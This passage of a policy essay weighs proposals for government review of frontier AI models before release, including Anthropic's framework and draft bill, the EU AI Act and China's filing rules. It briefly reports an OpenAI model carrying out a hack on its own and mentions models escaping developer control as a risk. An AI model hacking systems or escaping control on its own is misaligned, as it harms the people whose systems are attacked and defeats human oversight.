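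The agency could establish any of the first three without proving that the model was dangerous. Frances Kelsey did something similar when she wrote to Merrell that its thalidomide application was incomplete. The third would also address hurried tests, such as UK AISI's test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for which it had less than a week. A developer would probably give evaluators more time if rushing them could block the release of its next model.

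But Anthropic does not propose that an evaluator approve each model before release. The developer must publish a system card when it releases a substantially more capable model. It must also "regularly" engage an evaluator to review its risk reports, but a new model could reach the public between two reviews.

One optional safeguard would let the agency act on grounds of danger only if the developer's assessment or the outside evaluation had already found a significant risk. This would prevent an official from inventing a danger, but it would give the evaluator much of the real power. The FAA got into difficulty by relying on Boeing's own employees. Anthropic anticipates the problem and suggests licensing evaluators, paying them from a common fund, rating their work and assigning them at random. These measures matter because the agency would have no other way to stop a model whose evaluator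 was too lenient.

Anthropic's summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, adds that lawmakers could start with a lighter approach and strengthen it as models and evaluators improve. That is sensible if Congress does return to the subject, but it did not strengthen drug approval until 24 years after the 1938 Act, following another disaster.

### The draft bill and political abuse

The October draft omitted several of the framework's protections. Evaluators would register with Commerce, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators would certify their own qualifications. A lawyer quoted in Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome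 audits.

The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) explains that Commerce could ask a judge in Washington to halt a model only if the model posed an imminent and catastrophic risk. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. According to Hashim, the judge would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. The draft did not require the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

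A requirement to show that harm is imminent suits emergencies better than it suits pre-release review. A developer's safeguards may be plainly inadequate even when nobody can name an attacker who is about to exploit them. The FDA could not have met that requirement for thalidomide before the news from Germany.

In the earlier example, the wording of the standard can decide whether the developer repairs the fault. A hold would cost the developer $500 million, and the developer makes the repair once the chance of a hold passes 7%. If Commerce sues over such faults half the time and the judge agrees in 40% of those cases, the chance is 20% and the developer makes the repair. If the strict standard means judges agree in only 10% of cases, the chance falls to 5% and the developer ships the model with the fault.

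Safety advocates reacted angrily. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described Anthropic as a company known for promoting safety that was now on the defensive. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, argued that the bill would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a model, because it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risks. It would also displace state safety laws such as California's, while giving Commerce no authority to set standards for evaluators or for safe models. In June, Anthropic had said that federal law should replace state law only if it was at least as strong as the framework.

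An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the framework's proposals. Part of it does, since the framework lists court enforcement as an option. But on blocking releases and qualifying evaluators, the framework also offered stronger options, and the draft consistently took the weaker ones. Hashim does credit the bill with good provisions on companies' security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that, after the criticism, Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

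Anthropic's experience with the export-control order in June probably explains much of this caution. Hashim sees the bill as the work of a company trying to protect itself after a capricious administration targeted it.

Safeguards are a better answer to the fear of political abuse than a weak law. An official who can block a product worth billions of dollars can use that power to punish a critic or help a friend, and AI models, unlike drugs and aircraft, also answer questions about politics. An independent agency, published standards, written reasons and a quick appeal would all make abuse harder. Anthropic suggests that the agency hold all equally capable models to the same standard. It also suggests allowing temporary blocks in emergencies, which would lapse after a set time unless a court upheld them. The government could then act within hours, but it would have to prove its case in court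 to keep a block in place.

The danger also remains without a new law, because officials can improvise, as they did with export controls in June. A new law would prevent this only if Congress also limited the use of export controls for the same purpose. The developer obligations in Anthropic's framework don't mention export controls.

The FRONTIER Act, proposed on 23 July by members of Congress including two Republicans and a Democrat, would require independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also displace state laws on frontier AI, but Hashim considers it much stronger than Anthropic's draft, partly because it sets standards for evaluators.

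Another House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Its sponsors unveiled it after an OpenAI model carried out a hack by itself (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). This power would help in a crisis, but the FDA's experience suggests that officials seldom use emergency powers.

### Amodei's November plan and the charge of capture

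In the essay that announced Anthropic's delays, Amodei also proposed a broader law. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the essay as a sequel to a September essay that called for a slowdown. The law would have five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that helps build better AI, and measures to pace development generally. Under the proposal, the government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

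Parekh (2026), in *AI*, considers the speed limit the essay's most novel idea. It would cover companies' internal use of models, which OpenAI's proposed pre-release tests would largely miss. In this respect the plan is closer to *Certified Safe* and to the rules on human drug trials, which apply long before a drug goes on sale.

Such a rule would be hard to enforce from outside, because somebody would have to decide when a model was "much stronger" and notice if engineers used it early. The embedded evaluators might do both, since they would have the same access as employees. This would reverse the arrangement at Boeing, where company staff acted for the regulator. Outsiders who spend years inside a company can still grow sympathetic to it, so it would matter who paid the evaluators and how often they changed posts.

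*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the plan's reception outside Anthropic as chilly. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026). Critics use the term to mean that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself, usually by burdening smaller rivals.

The charge has some force. A review that costs $20 million would take 0.2% of revenue from a company with $10 billion in revenue, but 40% from one with $50 million. A waiting period for all companies would also tend to keep the leading company, then Anthropic, ahead. Companies that help write the tests may favour tests that their own models already pass.

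The usual reply is to exempt smaller companies. Anthropic's proposal would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations (individual steps of arithmetic) and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. This protects most new companies, but a developer with $400 million in revenue and a $900 million research budget would be exempt however dangerous its model was. Training also gets cheaper, so Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on abilities may eventually be needed. The government could instead pay for reviews of small developers' most dangerous models.

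A company's support for regulation doesn't prove that the regulation is bad. Aircraft manufacturers asked for federal rules in the 1920s. With AI, the October draft is better evidence of regulatory capture than the November plan. The draft would mainly have protected large developers from the government. It would have done little to burden their smaller competitors, which is the kind of capture critics usually describe.

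Amodei may get a more receptive audience in 2027. Parekh points out that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. To enact a law, they would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### Powers already in force in Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The developer does not need the Commission's approval before release.

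Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and access to a model in order to evaluate it. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, it can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Companies that do not comply risk fines of up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

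The Commission therefore has a legal right to examine a model, which UK AISI lacks. A developer with $50 billion in revenue would risk a fine of up to $1.5 billion for refusing access. But the Commission bears most of the burden of showing that something is wrong, and a model can be on the market for months before it does so. By early December the Commission had held these powers for only four months, too short a time to show how developers will respond.

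China comes closer to requiring approval. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI services to the Chinese public have had to complete a security assessment and file with the internet regulator if the service could influence public opinion. This is formally a filing, but in practice a company waits for the authorities to accept it before a public launch. Baidu released its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to selected users in March 2023 and opened it to everyone that August, after officials cleared it. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024.

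A technical standard published in 2024 sets out what companies should test. They need a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model should also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. A national standard with similar requirements took effect in November 2025.

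The Chinese system is evidence that governments can review AI before release. Officials have processed hundreds of services using numerical standards that developers can check for themselves. The system has also changed what developers build, since Chinese chatbots routinely decline to discuss subjects such as the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square.

That example also supports the objection about political abuse. The standard covers discrimination and commercial secrets, but it lists political content first. Counting forbidden answers is much easier than finding out whether a model could help somebody make a weapon, so the system provides less evidence that regulators could judge catastrophic risks. The filing rules do not cover models that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad.

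### Foreign and open-weight models

An American veto would not stop a foreign company from building the same model. Carpenter and Ezell warn that developers might also move to countries with lighter rules. They argue that countries would need similar rules because harm from AI can cross borders easily. A dangerous drug on sale in one country mainly harms people there, but someone could use a model released anywhere to attack a power grid in another country.

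The history of drug regulation is somewhat reassuring, because European countries once had weaker approval standards than the United States and moved towards the American ones. Controlling access to a large market gives a regulator influence over foreign companies, which must satisfy the FDA to sell drugs to Americans. An AI regulator could have similar influence over foreign developers that want American business customers.

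An American power to block releases would be much less effective against a foreign developer that published its weights for anyone to download. Such a developer may have no American customers to lose, and nobody can recall the copies. For an American developer planning to publish its weights, though, the inability to recall copies strengthens the case for review before release, because the later remedies in Anthropic's framework would do little good.

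According to Parekh, Amodei and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, have disagreed all year about China and open-weight AI. Amodei rejects a general pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He favours a slower pace, continued export controls on China, and safety talks with its government. OpenAI also wants democratic countries to develop compatible rules. Neither plan would bind a foreign developer that refused to take part.

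How much a veto achieves against such competition depends on which models people can already get. If a new model would give attackers an ability that no available model has, holding it back for three months gives hospitals and banks that time to repair their systems. But if a free foreign model can do the same thing, the hold protects nobody and deprives defenders of a useful tool. Anthropic made this argument about Fable 5 in June. A regulator could test the claim by giving the same tasks to the new model and the best ones already available, as drug companies do when they compare a new medicine with an existing treatment.
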